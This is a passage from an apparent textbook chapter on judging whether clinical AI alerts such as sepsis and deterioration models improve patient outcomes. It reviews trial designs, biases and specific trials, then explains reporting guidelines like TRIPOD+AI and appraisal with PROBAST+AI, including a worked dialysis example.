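After their alert went live, the two children's emergency departments gave antibiotics a little sooner, but nobody knows how quickly they would have given them without it. An impact study needs a comparison to estimate this. Researchers have tried several designs, and some give much stronger evidence than others that a model caused a fall in deaths.

| Design | Groups | When it fits | Main threat |
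|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-randomised | Patients whose alerts staff see, and patients whose alerts the software hides | The alert concerns one patient and one quick action | Contamination, because the same staff treat both groups |
| Cluster-randomised | Wards, teams or shifts with and without the alert | The alert changes how a whole team works | Chance differences between a few units, and patients who move between them |
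| Stepped-wedge | Wards that switch the alert on at different times, in random order | The hospital plans to introduce it everywhere | Changes over time |
| Before-and-after | The same hospital in two periods | The alert is already live everywhere | Changes over time, with no other ward to reveal them |
| Early and late response | Patients whose alert staff answered quickly, and the rest | Every patient has the alert | Confounding by how busy the staff were and how sick the patient was |

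Contamination can distort a result in either direction. A nurse who sees sepsis alerts for some patients may start checking the others more carefully, which hides part of the benefit. But if the alerts take up so much time that the other patients get less attention, the benefit will look larger than it is.

Randomising whole wards avoids most of this, but it takes more patients. Statisticians multiply the sample size by

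design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of patients per ward and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. With 100 patients per ward and an ICC of just 0.01, the trial needs about twice as many patients.

### Which outcome to measure

Most trials of alerts measure a step in care, such as the time to antibiotics, because detecting a difference in deaths requires far more patients. In the invented example used earlier, an alert averted 2.2 deaths among 410 patients with sepsis, or about half a percentage point. A trial would need about 55,000 patients with sepsis per arm to detect a fall in mortality from 10% to 9.5%, compared with about 1,600 per arm to detect a rise in complete treatment from 48% to 53%.

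In a 2026 trial in two San Diego emergency departments, a language model checked sepsis care against SEP-1, the US quality standard, and gave doctors feedback in time to act on it. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but that there was no significant effect on intensive care admissions or 30-day mortality. The trial had only 301 patients. If 10% of the control group died, a trial of this size would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if mortality in the feedback group was about 2% or lower.

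Small numbers are only one reason care can improve while mortality stays the same. The patients who get antibiotics sooner may be those with possible sepsis, for whom timing seems to matter little. Others may die of something antibiotics can't treat. Extra treatment also has harms, which can cancel part of the gain.

The result also depends on which patients are counted. In the before-and-after studies described earlier, staff may have found milder cases of sepsis once they were looking for them. If 100 of 1,000 patients with sepsis die, adding 100 mild cases with two deaths lowers mortality from 10% to 9.3% without saving anyone. Counting deaths among everyone admitted avoids this problem, but it dilutes any real effect by including thousands of patients who never had sepsis.

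### Comparing quick and slow responses

The best-known mortality figure for TREWS, the Johns Hopkins alert with high uptake, comes from a comparison of quick and slow responses. Adams and colleagues published the study in 2022, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews it. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) than when nobody did in that time, or 18.7% lower in relative terms (9.4% to 27.0%).

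TREWS was in use for all 6,877 patients, so the study doesn't compare having the system with not having it. A doctor who has time to answer an alert within minutes probably also has time to care for the patient well in other ways. The earlier study of TREWS users showed that clinicians responded more slowly when their unit had many alerts, and more often dismissed alerts for patients without the usual symptoms. Such patients may do worse with or without TREWS. The bias could also make fast responses look less helpful than they are, if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look sickest. Taj and colleagues rate the risk of bias as serious.

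Even an unbiased figure would overstate what a hospital gains by switching the system on. If clinicians confirmed 60% of alerts quickly and the other 40% had no benefit, the average benefit per flagged patient would be about 2 points rather than 3.3. It would be even smaller if some of those clinicians would have spotted the sepsis without the alert.

A second problem affects *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), which covers 35,627 ward admissions. The model raised an alert for 2,906 of these patients. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours, and the researchers put the rest in a "usual care" group. Cardiac arrest occurred in 1.06% of the patients who were reassessed or treated and 2.07% of the usual care group. The adjusted risk ratio was 0.54 (0.20 to 0.88).

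A patient whose heart stops an hour after the alert, before anyone has responded, is counted in the usual care group, so everyone in the other group must have gone without an arrest until a doctor or nurse responded. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. The percentages correspond to only about 15 and 31 arrests, so a few early ones could account for much of the difference. The researchers could avoid the bias by counting arrests only from 24 hours after the alert for every patient.

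### Before and after the launch

COMPOSER is the deep-learning model that sent alerts to emergency nurses in San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after. The researchers used the earlier data to forecast what would have happened without the alerts, allowing for season, severity of illness and longer trends.

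| Outcome | Before | Forecast without the alert | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8% to 13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Received the full sepsis bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5% to 51.0%) | 53.4% |

(The sepsis bundle is a set of tests and treatments that hospitals should complete within a few hours.)

The main result is that mortality was 1.9 percentage points (0.3 to 3.5) lower than forecast, or 22 fewer deaths in five months. Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The rest of the gap is a rise that the statistical model predicted but that didn't happen. Without the forecast, the data are compatible with anything from a 2.7-point fall to a 1.1-point rise. The forecast may still be right, since the alert ran from December to April, when many hospitals are at their busiest. But both of the earlier winters included large waves of covid-19, which could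 have made the forecast too high.

The departments also recorded more sepsis after the launch, about 7.9 cases a day compared with 7.2 before. The season could explain the increase, or staff could have been finding more cases. Recorded severity did not change, which makes a large increase in mild cases less likely.

The researchers suggest that the alert worked by getting nurses to call doctors, because patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to call. However, the adjusted time saved was almost the same when the nurse answered that treatment was already under way (20 and 19 hours, relative to the same reference group), so the nurse's answer may reflect how obvious the sepsis was. Deaths fell significantly at one of the two hospitals, which serves many poorer patients, but not at the other, a specialist referral centre. The study did not measure harm to patients who had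 no sepsis.

A staggered launch is stronger because hospitals with the alert can be compared with hospitals that don't have it yet. Taj and colleagues describe a 19-hospital programme in which nurses at a remote centre reviewed hourly deterioration scores and called the local rapid response team, which assesses patients who are getting worse. Of 43,949 hospital stays that reached the alert threshold, 15,487 were at hospitals where the programme was live. Mortality within 30 days was lower in those stays, with an adjusted relative risk of 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90). The hospitals did not start in random order, so the early ones may already have had better rapid response teams.

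In July 2026 RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey health system, announced a larger effect. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which updates every 15 minutes, to summon rapid response teams automatically. *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% in a study of 23,132 such patients at 11 hospitals. The 18% is the fall in the odds of death after adjustment for risk. Without adjustment the odds fell by 24%, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from differences between the patients in the two periods, and the adjustment may have missed other differences.

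The hospitals introduced staff training along with the alerts, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. In a statement from RWJBarnabas Health, the study's senior author said, "The mortality benefit was not produced by an algorithm," and credited "the partnership around the algorithm," which is a fair interpretation given the study's design.

Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* also reports that rapid response calls rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays. The alert was meant to prompt these calls at RWJBarnabas, but *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) counts them as a bad outcome. The study covered 9,938 patients at one academic hospital that used the same index. It used regression discontinuity, which compares patients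 just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be almost equally ill.

The alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. If staff used the alert to treat patients before they needed a rapid response team, the fall is an improvement. If staff handled the problem themselves instead of calling the team, patients may be no better off. Judging the two programmes by rapid response calls alone would make one of them a failure.

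### Randomising patients

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, which discriminated weakly elsewhere. For five months in 2019, the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland randomised adults to have their alerts shown or hidden. When alerts were shown, doctors saw a flag that did not interrupt their work, and a pharmacist got an automatic message. The analysis covered 598 patients with sepsis.

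| | Alert shown (285) | Alert hidden (313) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of the first 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |

The second measure combines survival with length of stay, so it can improve because fewer patients die or because survivors go home earlier. Combining the two lets a small trial detect a benefit to patients, but an improvement in the combined measure doesn't establish that the alert saved lives.

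Taj and colleagues judge this trial to be at low risk of bias. The same doctors and pharmacists treated both groups, and any extra vigilance that carried over to the control group would have made the difference smaller. But Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that the new workflow was effective enough for the trial to end early (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*). Trials that stop early because of good results tend to overestimate the effect, because they are most likely to stop when chance has inflated the results. The trial also can't show whether the doctors would have been any faster without the pharmacist.

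An older trial that randomised individual patients had mixed results. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* covers 571 patients on eight medical wards at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. For each patient, the software either sent alerts from a validated deterioration algorithm to the rapid response team or hid them. Transfers to intensive care were almost equal, at 17.8% and 18.2%, but with so few patients the true difference could be about six percentage points in either direction. Patients whose alerts reached the team spent an average of 8.4 days in hospital, compared with 9.4 for the others.

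### Randomising shifts, beds and wards

A trial in a Thai emergency department is unusual because both groups had an alert, raised by a machine-learning model on some shifts and by a conventional rule on others. Taj and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.93 for the model, significantly better than that of three standard scores. Among 574 patients with sepsis, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour on the model's shifts, compared with 60.1% on the rule's shifts. The median wait for antibiotics was 46 minutes with the model and 50 minutes with the rule.

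Four minutes is a small gain for such an improvement in prediction, but the typical patient in this department waited only 50 minutes, so even a perfect model couldn't have saved much time. At MetroHealth, where the typical wait was three hours, a much larger gain followed the introduction of a weaker model.

*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested an on-screen display of patients' changing risk on an 85-bed cardiology and heart surgery ward. Beds were randomised, so staff could see the display for some of the 10,422 inpatient visits and not for others. The hospital trained staff to use the display but did not require any particular response. There was no change in the primary outcome, which combined death, cardiac arrest, and emergency intubation, surgery or transfer to intensive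 care.

The scores were still informative. Patients whose score spiked stayed 6.8 days on average, compared with 3.4 for the rest, although a longer stay also gives a score more time to spike. The trial's main weakness was that clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with a display. They tended to move sicker patients into those beds, apparently because they valued the display. Keim-Malpass and colleagues dropped patients from the analysis once they were moved, which undermined the randomisation.

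A much larger trial of the CONCERN early warning system, which applies machine learning to what nurses write in the record, had a positive result. The cluster-randomised trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died on units with the system and 0.95% on units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Stays were also shorter on units with the system.

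CONCERN complicates the earlier discussion of label leakage. A model that detects a nurse's worry from the notes gives that nurse no new information, and it might do badly in a test restricted to predictions made before anyone suspected a problem. It could still help by alerting a doctor who hasn't read the notes. Leakage from a doctor's orders offers no such benefit when the same doctor receives the alert.

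### The SCREEN trial

The largest randomised trial of a sepsis alert tested a rule that a nurse could apply without a computer. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports on this trial, SCREEN, which ran at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The software raised an alert if a patient had two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes a stepped-wedge design in which all 45 wards began with the alerts hidden and five more wards, in random order, switched them on in each new period. Each alert went to two nurses and the medical team, and the bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it.

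The analysis covered 60,055 patients. Within 90 days, 3.2% of patients on wards with live alerts had died in hospital, compared with 3.1% on wards with hidden alerts. After adjustment, the relative risk of death was 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93), a statistically significant reduction. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* is sceptical of a result that appears only after adjustment.

This design requires adjustment for time, though, because more of the patients with live alerts come from the later months. An unadjusted comparison would partly compare later patients with earlier ones. In the invented figures below, live alerts lower mortality by 15% in both periods, but patients are sicker in the second.

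| Period | Alerts hidden | Alerts live |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 120 of 6,000 died (2.0%) | 68 of 4,000 died (1.7%) |
| Late | 160 of 4,000 died (4.0%) | 204 of 6,000 died (3.4%) |
| Both | 280 of 10,000 died (2.8%) | 272 of 10,000 died (2.7%) |

Something similar probably happened in SCREEN, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, notes that 11.8% of patients in the live-alert group had covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group. A larger share of the live-alert group also had weakened immune systems. So the adjustment goes in the right direction, but its size depends on how well a statistical model can account for the pandemic's uneven effect across wards.

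The other outcomes are a reason for caution. With live alerts, there were more emergency calls for cardiac arrest (adjusted odds ratio 1.24, interval 1.02 to 1.50), more new dialysis or similar kidney treatment (1.20, 1.11 to 1.31) and more *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics (1.30, 1.03 to 1.65). Fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure. The increase in gut infections fits with the greater use of antibiotics. The increase in dialysis is harder to attribute to the alerts, and more likely arose because the adjustment did not fully account for patients with live alerts being sicker. The same confounding could affect the mortality figure, although it would tend to hide a benefit rather than create one.

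### Are the falls in mortality believable?

A simple check compares the number of deaths averted with the number of patients whose care visibly changed. SCREEN's adjusted result implies one death averted for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths in all. If all of these were averted among the 4,299 patients who triggered a live alert, mortality in that group fell by 3.3 percentage points. The share of that group who received new antibiotics was 8.6 percentage points higher than among patients with hidden alerts. The table repeats this calculation for COMPOSER and RWJBarnabas, using adjusted mortality estimates.

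| Programme | Fall in mortality | Change in recorded care | Extra patients treated per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | 1.9 points | Full sepsis bundle, up 5.0 points | 2.6 |
| SCREEN | 3.3 points | New antibiotics, up 8.6 points | 2.6 |
| RWJBarnabas | 3.3 points | Rapid response calls, up 12.2 points | 3.7 |

The true effects are probably smaller than the published ones. Only about one in ten patients in the COMPOSER study died, so completing the bundle for 100 more of them can't prevent 38 deaths unless those 100 were far sicker than average. However, the alerts may also have led to earlier treatment for patients who would have received it later anyway. These counts leave that out, and it could be a large part of the benefit.

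The relative reductions are also surprisingly similar, ranging from 15% to 19% in SCREEN, the 19-hospital programme, COMPOSER, RWJBarnabas and TREWS, even though the tools range from a three-sign rule to a deep neural network. Perhaps they are similar because each hospital started watching deteriorating patients more closely, whichever tool it used. Publication bias could produce the same pattern, because a study of this size needs an effect about this large to reach statistical significance, and programmes without a significant effect are written up less often.

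### Alerts from heart tracings

Models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) are a useful comparison because researchers have tested them in several large trials. An ECG takes a few minutes and costs little. The models check for signs of weak pumping by the heart (a low ejection fraction), which doctors normally confirm with an ultrasound scan. Taj and colleagues review three of the trials.

| Trial | Patients | Main result | Deaths |
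|---|---|---|---|
| US primary care, 2021 | 22,641 | New diagnoses of weak heart pump rose from 1.6% to 2.1% (odds ratio 1.32, 1.01 to 1.61) | Not the main outcome |
| Taiwan, hospital inpatients, 2025 | 13,631 | New diagnoses rose from 1.1% to 1.5% (hazard ratio 1.50, 1.11 to 2.03) | 4.3% and 4.5% at 30 days (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17) |
| Taiwan, alert for risk of death, 2024 | 15,965 | The main outcome was death | 3.6% and 4.3% at 90 days |

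In the American trial, the model flagged 6% of patients in both groups, but only half the care teams saw the results. Doctors diagnosed a weak heart pump in 19.5% of flagged patients when they saw the flag and in 14.5% when they did not. Most of the flagged patients who were diagnosed would therefore have received the diagnosis without the model. Across everyone tested, showing doctors the results led to five extra diagnoses per 1,000 people. That figure can't be calculated from sensitivity and specificity alone, because it also depends on what doctors would have found on their own.

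In the 2025 trial, more diagnoses made no difference to deaths within 30 days, but the drugs for a weak heart usually take longer than that to show their benefit. Taj and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias because the researchers changed the main outcome and updated the trial registry after data collection had ended.

The 2024 trial, the most impressive of the three, tested a model that estimated the risk of death directly and sent a warning to the patient's doctor. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports that high-risk patients received more intensive care when their doctor got the warning, and that their hazard ratio for death was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90) compared with high-risk patients whose doctor didn't. Cardiac deaths were 0.2% with the warning and 2.4% without it, but the interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.01 to 0.56, so the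 size of the reduction is very uncertain. The researchers don't fully know how the warning saved lives. Doctors can't tell from a high risk score alone what to do, so by the reasoning in the section on accurate predictions, this trial might easily have failed.

### Does a better model help more?

In reviews of randomised trials, alerts change care more reliably than they change outcomes. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) covers ten trials with about 100,000 patients, five testing AI and five testing other decision support. Eight found an improvement in some measure of care, and two reported lower mortality. Taj and colleagues reviewed nine studies and found better care in most of them. Four reported fewer deaths, but only one of those four was randomised.

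A model that predicts only modestly well can help if staff respond well to it. Version 1 of Epic's model got antibiotics to patients faster at MetroHealth, where a pharmacist was ready to act on it. An informative model can fail to help if nobody has to respond to it, as happened with the display on the heart ward. Because the hospitals and patients differed, this comparison can't show how much of the difference in results was due to the workflow. The Thai trial, which varied the method of prediction, found a modest gain from the better model.

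*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* presents Epic's model as a failure and TREWS as a success, and gives much of the credit to clinicians' involvement in TREWS's design. That may be right, but the evidence on patient outcomes is stronger for Epic's version 1, which had a favourable result in a small randomised trial. The mortality evidence for TREWS comes from comparing quick with slow responses.

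A hospital's room for improvement may matter as much as the model or the workflow. COMPOSER's mortality benefit appeared at the hospital serving poorer patients, and MetroHealth, also a safety-net hospital, was slow to give antibiotics at the start. Two examples don't establish a rule, but a hospital that already treats most sepsis within an hour should expect less benefit from an alert than the published trials suggest.

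Researchers could measure what the prediction itself contributes by randomising wards to the model's alerts, to a simple rule that produces the same number of alerts, or to extra nursing rounds without any alert. Columbia University's completed trial of a simple rule, *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, instead compared sending alerts to nurses, to prescribing clinicians, and to both.

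### Can trials keep up with the software?

Developers sometimes object, with reason, that a trial takes years and the software changes in the meantime. SCREEN's last follow-up was in October 2021, and its results came out more than three years later. Keim-Malpass and colleagues registered their trial in April 2020 and published it in February 2026. The review by Taj and colleagues includes a trial of GPT-4, in which doctors with access to the chatbot scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 several times by the time of the review, so the result is weak evidence of how much a current model would help a doctor.

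However, much of the delay came after data collection, which took MetroHealth only five months. The record system can randomise patients, hide half the alerts and extract the outcomes, so a trial of an alert needs far less staff time than a trial of a drug. Researchers can also switch alerts on and off for a whole hospital. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2024), a hospital alternated every seven days between sending doctors reminders about unfinished sepsis care and sending none. Adherence to care guidelines improved, but the trial was too small to assess mortality. When the alternating periods are short, slow changes over time barely bias the comparison, though doctors' habits from a week with alerts can carry over into the next.

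A hospital that plans to launch an alert ward by ward can randomize the order of the wards, which takes almost no extra effort and makes the launch a stepped-wedge trial. After the launch, it can keep hiding alerts for a small random share of patients to test each update. Withholding alerts is easier to defend while their benefit is uncertain. Once there is strong evidence that they help, the hospital could compare the new version with the old one instead of with no alert.

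Quick trials at one hospital can't show whether an alert prevents deaths. The illustrative hospital sees 410 patients with sepsis a year and would need about 270 years to enrol 55,000 in each arm. But 731 hospitals were using version 2 of Epic's model in August 2025. If each of them saw 410 cases a year, they could together enrol that many in a little over four months. A trial randomised by ward would take longer, and a joint trial would need a shared definition of sepsis and an agreed response to the alert. A trial that large could also compare hospitals where a pharmacist or a rapid response team answers the alert with hospitals where it only appears on a screen.

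## Reporting standards and tools for judging studies

Most hospitals will never run a large trial of a sepsis alert, so they have to decide whether to use one mainly from other people's papers. Two kinds of document can help. A reporting guideline lists what authors should include in a paper, such as how they defined sepsis and handled missing blood results. An appraisal tool is a set of questions for judging whether a study's methods were good enough to trust its results.

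### A guideline for each stage

| Type of study | Guideline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Building a prediction model, or testing its accuracy | TRIPOD+AI (2024) | 27 items |
| Accuracy of a diagnostic test | STARD-AI (2025) | The older STARD checklist with items on AI added |
| First live use | DECIDE-AI (2022) | 17 items on AI and 10 general ones |
| Plan for a randomised trial | SPIRIT-AI (2020) | 15 items added to the SPIRIT checklist |
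| Results of a randomised trial | CONSORT-AI (2020) | 14 items added to the CONSORT checklist |
| Building or testing a large language model | TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Includes items on prompts, tuning and updates |

A team with a new sepsis alert might use four of these in turn: TRIPOD+AI for the paper on the model's accuracy, DECIDE-AI for a report on the first weeks of live alerts, SPIRIT-AI for the trial plan and CONSORT-AI for the results. Silent trials have no agreed standard yet. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for ultrasound staff, the items in SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI include the algorithm's version, how input data are handled and how errors are analysed.

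STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI are easy to confuse because both can apply to diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* uses dental examples to distinguish them: STARD-AI suits a study of how accurately an AI system finds root fractures on X-rays, while TRIPOD+AI suits a model that predicts how a treatment will turn out. STARD-AI is the newest of the six. It came out in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's online catalogue entry, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*.

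Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) did not consider large language models when they developed the checklist in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, but TRIPOD-LLM covers them. If a language model estimates sepsis risk from nurses' notes, for example, rewording the prompt may change its answer, so readers need to know the wording.

More guidelines are likely. A group that includes two leaders of the TRIPOD+AI project is preparing TRIPOD-Code, a guideline on sharing the code behind a model. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, call for a guideline specific to such trials. They point out that current standards for trials omit system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a language model.

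### What a good TRIPOD+AI entry contains

TRIPOD+AI is the relevant guideline for most prediction models, because few get beyond building and testing. It applies to simple regression models as well as machine learning and replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. Collins and colleagues developed it through two survey rounds, with 170 and then 200 respondents, and a consensus meeting.

The table shows the items that matter most at the bedside, with invented entries for a sepsis alert.

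| Item | Poor entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and users | "Supports clinicians in managing sepsis" | The alert prompts a nurse to examine an adult on a general ward within 15 minutes, before anyone has ordered cultures, lactate or antibiotics |
| Outcome | "Sepsis" | Sepsis-3 within 12 hours of the score, with the exact rule, the reason for choosing it, and whether doctors order cultures equally readily for all groups of patients |
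| Calibration and clinical utility | "The AUROC was 0.86" | The AUROC with its confidence interval, a calibration curve, and net benefit at thresholds from 5% to 10% |
| Fairness | "The model does not use race" | Sensitivity and calibration by age, sex and ethnic group, with the number of sepsis cases in each group and what the developers did about any differences |
| Patient involvement | "We consulted patients" | Eight former sepsis patients discussed the threshold, and the team lowered it as a result |
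| Poor or missing inputs | "Not applicable" | Without a blood count from the last 24 hours, the screen shows "no score" instead of a low score |
| Code and model | "Available on request" | A public link to the analysis code, and terms on which outside researchers can run the model |

Readers need the intended use to interpret everything else, including whether the PPV is high enough.

Leaving out race, as in the poor entry on fairness, does not guarantee that a model is fair. The cost algorithm described earlier did not use race, yet it understated the needs of Black patients. Collins and colleagues therefore included fairness items throughout the checklist, from known health inequalities in the introduction to results for key subgroups. The number of cases in each group matters because figures from small groups are unreliable, as with the youngest patients in the Boston-area test of Epic's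 model.

Patient involvement was almost left off the list. In the second survey, 69% of respondents wanted to include it, just below the organisers' 70% threshold, but the steering group kept it for discussion at the consensus meeting. Authors can meet this item by stating that they involved no patients, but an entry that describes what patients changed is more useful.

The checklist has separate items for the analysis code and the model, and researchers can publish one without the other. A statistician needs the code to check for mistakes in how the researchers cleaned the data and calculated the results. A hospital that wants to test the model on its own patients needs the model itself, or at least a way to get scores from it.

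Several of the TRIPOD+AI items that a hospital most needs apply only to papers that develop a model. They include the reasons for the alert threshold, the details of the full model, how to handle poor input data, and how much expertise users need. A paper that only tests an existing model can omit them all and still follow TRIPOD+AI, so a hospital should also read the development paper, though a commercial product may not have one.

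Collins and colleagues recommend that authors submit a completed checklist showing the page or line where each item appears. The checklist for *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026), a study of heart transplant patients, has "None" beside the item on poor or missing inputs. This makes the gap easy to find, but a transplant team that wanted to use the model would have to write its own rule for a missing result.

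### How PROBAST+AI works

To judge a study's quality, Collins and colleagues recommend PROBAST (Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool) rather than TRIPOD+AI, which they state "is not a quality appraisal tool". *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates PROBAST for machine learning and divides it into two parts. One part covers how well the developers built the model, and the other covers how far readers can trust its reported accuracy.

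| Domain | Questions on development | Questions on evaluation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | 3 | 3 | Did the inclusions and exclusions produce a representative dataset? |
| Predictors | 4 | 4 | Were the predictors available at the time when staff would use the model? |
| Outcome | 4 | 4 | Did the assessors determine the outcome without using or knowing the predictors? |
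| Analysis | 5 | 7 | Was the sample size reasonable? |
| Total | 16 | 18 | |

Moons and colleagues compare developing a prediction model to manufacturing a drug. A company makes the drug once, but many teams can test it, and even a bad drug can be tested well. Moons and colleagues therefore rate a model's development for quality and its evaluation for risk of bias, the chance that the reported accuracy is systematically too high or too low. Small studies give imprecise results, which is a different problem from bias, although the assessment also includes a question about sample size.

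An assessor works through four steps:

1. Specify the intended use, including the patients, the setting, the outcome and the moment of prediction.
2. Decide whether the paper develops a model, evaluates one, or does both.
3. Answer the questions in each domain with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", then rate the concern about the domain as low, high or unclear.
4. Combine the domains into an overall judgement.

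A single "no" does not automatically make a domain high risk, because the assessor has to consider how much the fault could have changed the result. For example, a study with no external validation might be rated high risk for its analysis, but the assessor can still lower the overall risk rating if the developers used a very large dataset and sound internal validation, and the other domains raise no concern.

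Assessors judge applicability separately from risk of bias, for every domain except analysis. They consider whether the patients, predictors and outcome match their own intended use, so two hospitals can reach different judgements about the same paper. A study of a sepsis alert in intensive care could have a low risk of bias and still raise high concern about applicability for a hospital that wants to use the alert on general wards.

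Some of the questions would expose faults described earlier. For example, asking when predictors become available would identify the studies that predicted deaths in hospital from diagnosis codes. The question about determining the outcome without the predictors is hard to satisfy for sepsis, because the Sepsis-3 label depends on orders for cultures and antibiotics, and some models use such orders as inputs. No question deals directly with whether clinicians had already recognised the problem when the alert went off. ("Data leakage" in PROBAST+AI means that development data have got into the test, which is different from label leakage.) Moons and colleagues describe their questions as a minimum, and anyone assessing a sepsis alert should add one about whether clinicians had already recognised the problem.

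### A worked appraisal

People on peritoneal dialysis clean their blood at home with fluid that passes through a catheter in the abdomen. If the lining of the abdomen becomes infected, doctors want to know early whether treatment is likely to fail. Qiao and colleagues (2026) published a model to predict this, which they built on a Chinese dialysis registry and tested on patients from other areas in the same registry. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reviewed it along with six similar models in *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*. They used the original PROBAST, but their review has enough detail for a short appraisal with the evaluation part of PROBAST+AI.

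| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was the dataset representative? | The registry's patients match those for whom doctors would use the model | Probably yes |
| Did the assessors determine the outcome without the predictors? | The outcome is an infection that resists treatment, or removal of the catheter, within 14 days | No information |
| Did the test go beyond apparent performance? | It used patients from other areas | Yes |
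| Was the sample size reasonable? | 615 infections, with an AUROC of 0.74 (0.68 to 0.80) | Probably no |
| Did the researchers handle missing data properly? | The method is unclear | No information |
| Did they measure performance appropriately? | They reported the AUROC and a Hosmer-Lemeshow test, but no calibration slope or intercept | Probably no |

Readers can judge the sample size from the confidence interval. Its width suggests that only about 100 infections ended in the outcome, which is roughly the traditional minimum for a validation study and half the number recommended for a calibration curve.

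Wu and colleagues rated the outcome at low risk of bias, which may be too lenient. Doctors decide when to remove a catheter, and they may act sooner if a patient's test results look bad. If the model uses the same results, it is partly predicting how doctors react to them, and its accuracy will look better than it is.

They rated the analysis, and therefore the whole study, "unclear". That fits the missing data, because readers can't tell how the researchers handled them. But the lack of proper calibration results is a known weakness, so "high" would also be defensible. The AUROC of 0.74 could be about right under either rating. The main concern is the predicted risks, and a doctor should not rely on this study to tell a patient that the chance of losing the catheter is 30%.

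Applicability is of little concern for a dialysis centre in China. It is a greater concern for a European hospital, because the common bacteria, antibiotic choices and the point at which doctors remove a catheter all differ between countries. None of the seven models in the review came from Europe.

Qiao and colleagues also developed the model, so a full appraisal would include the 16 questions on development. Wu and colleagues found no explicit check for overfitting apart from the validation itself, which would count against the model's quality.

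Five of the seven models were rated at high overall risk of bias and the other two at unclear risk. Wu and colleagues asked the teams behind all seven papers for the calibration slope and intercept. Five replied, but none could supply figures beyond those already published, so readers can't count on getting missing calibration figures later.

### Complete reporting, sound methods and useful models

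Suppose a team tests a sepsis alert on 50,000 admissions, follows TRIPOD+AI fully, makes no mistakes in the analysis, and finds an AUROC of 0.52. The paper is complete and its methods are sound, but the model is useless. A low risk of bias in PROBAST+AI would mean only that the low AUROC is probably correct.

Complete reporting does not guarantee sound methods. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* describes a way to tell two kinds of liver cancer apart and states that it follows the core principles of STARD-AI. The study included 25 patients with each cancer. If a test correctly identified 20 of 25, its sensitivity would be 80%, with a confidence interval of about 61% to 91%. The even split also makes any PPV hard to apply in a clinic, where one of the two cancers is much more common. Readers can spot these problems because the paper reports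 the numbers, which is the main benefit of a reporting guideline.

Good reporting is far more common than evidence from live use. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* reviewed 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care and rated the reporting as good in 41. Only three of the 75 reported a prospective evaluation, so at least 38 of the well-reported studies did not report one.

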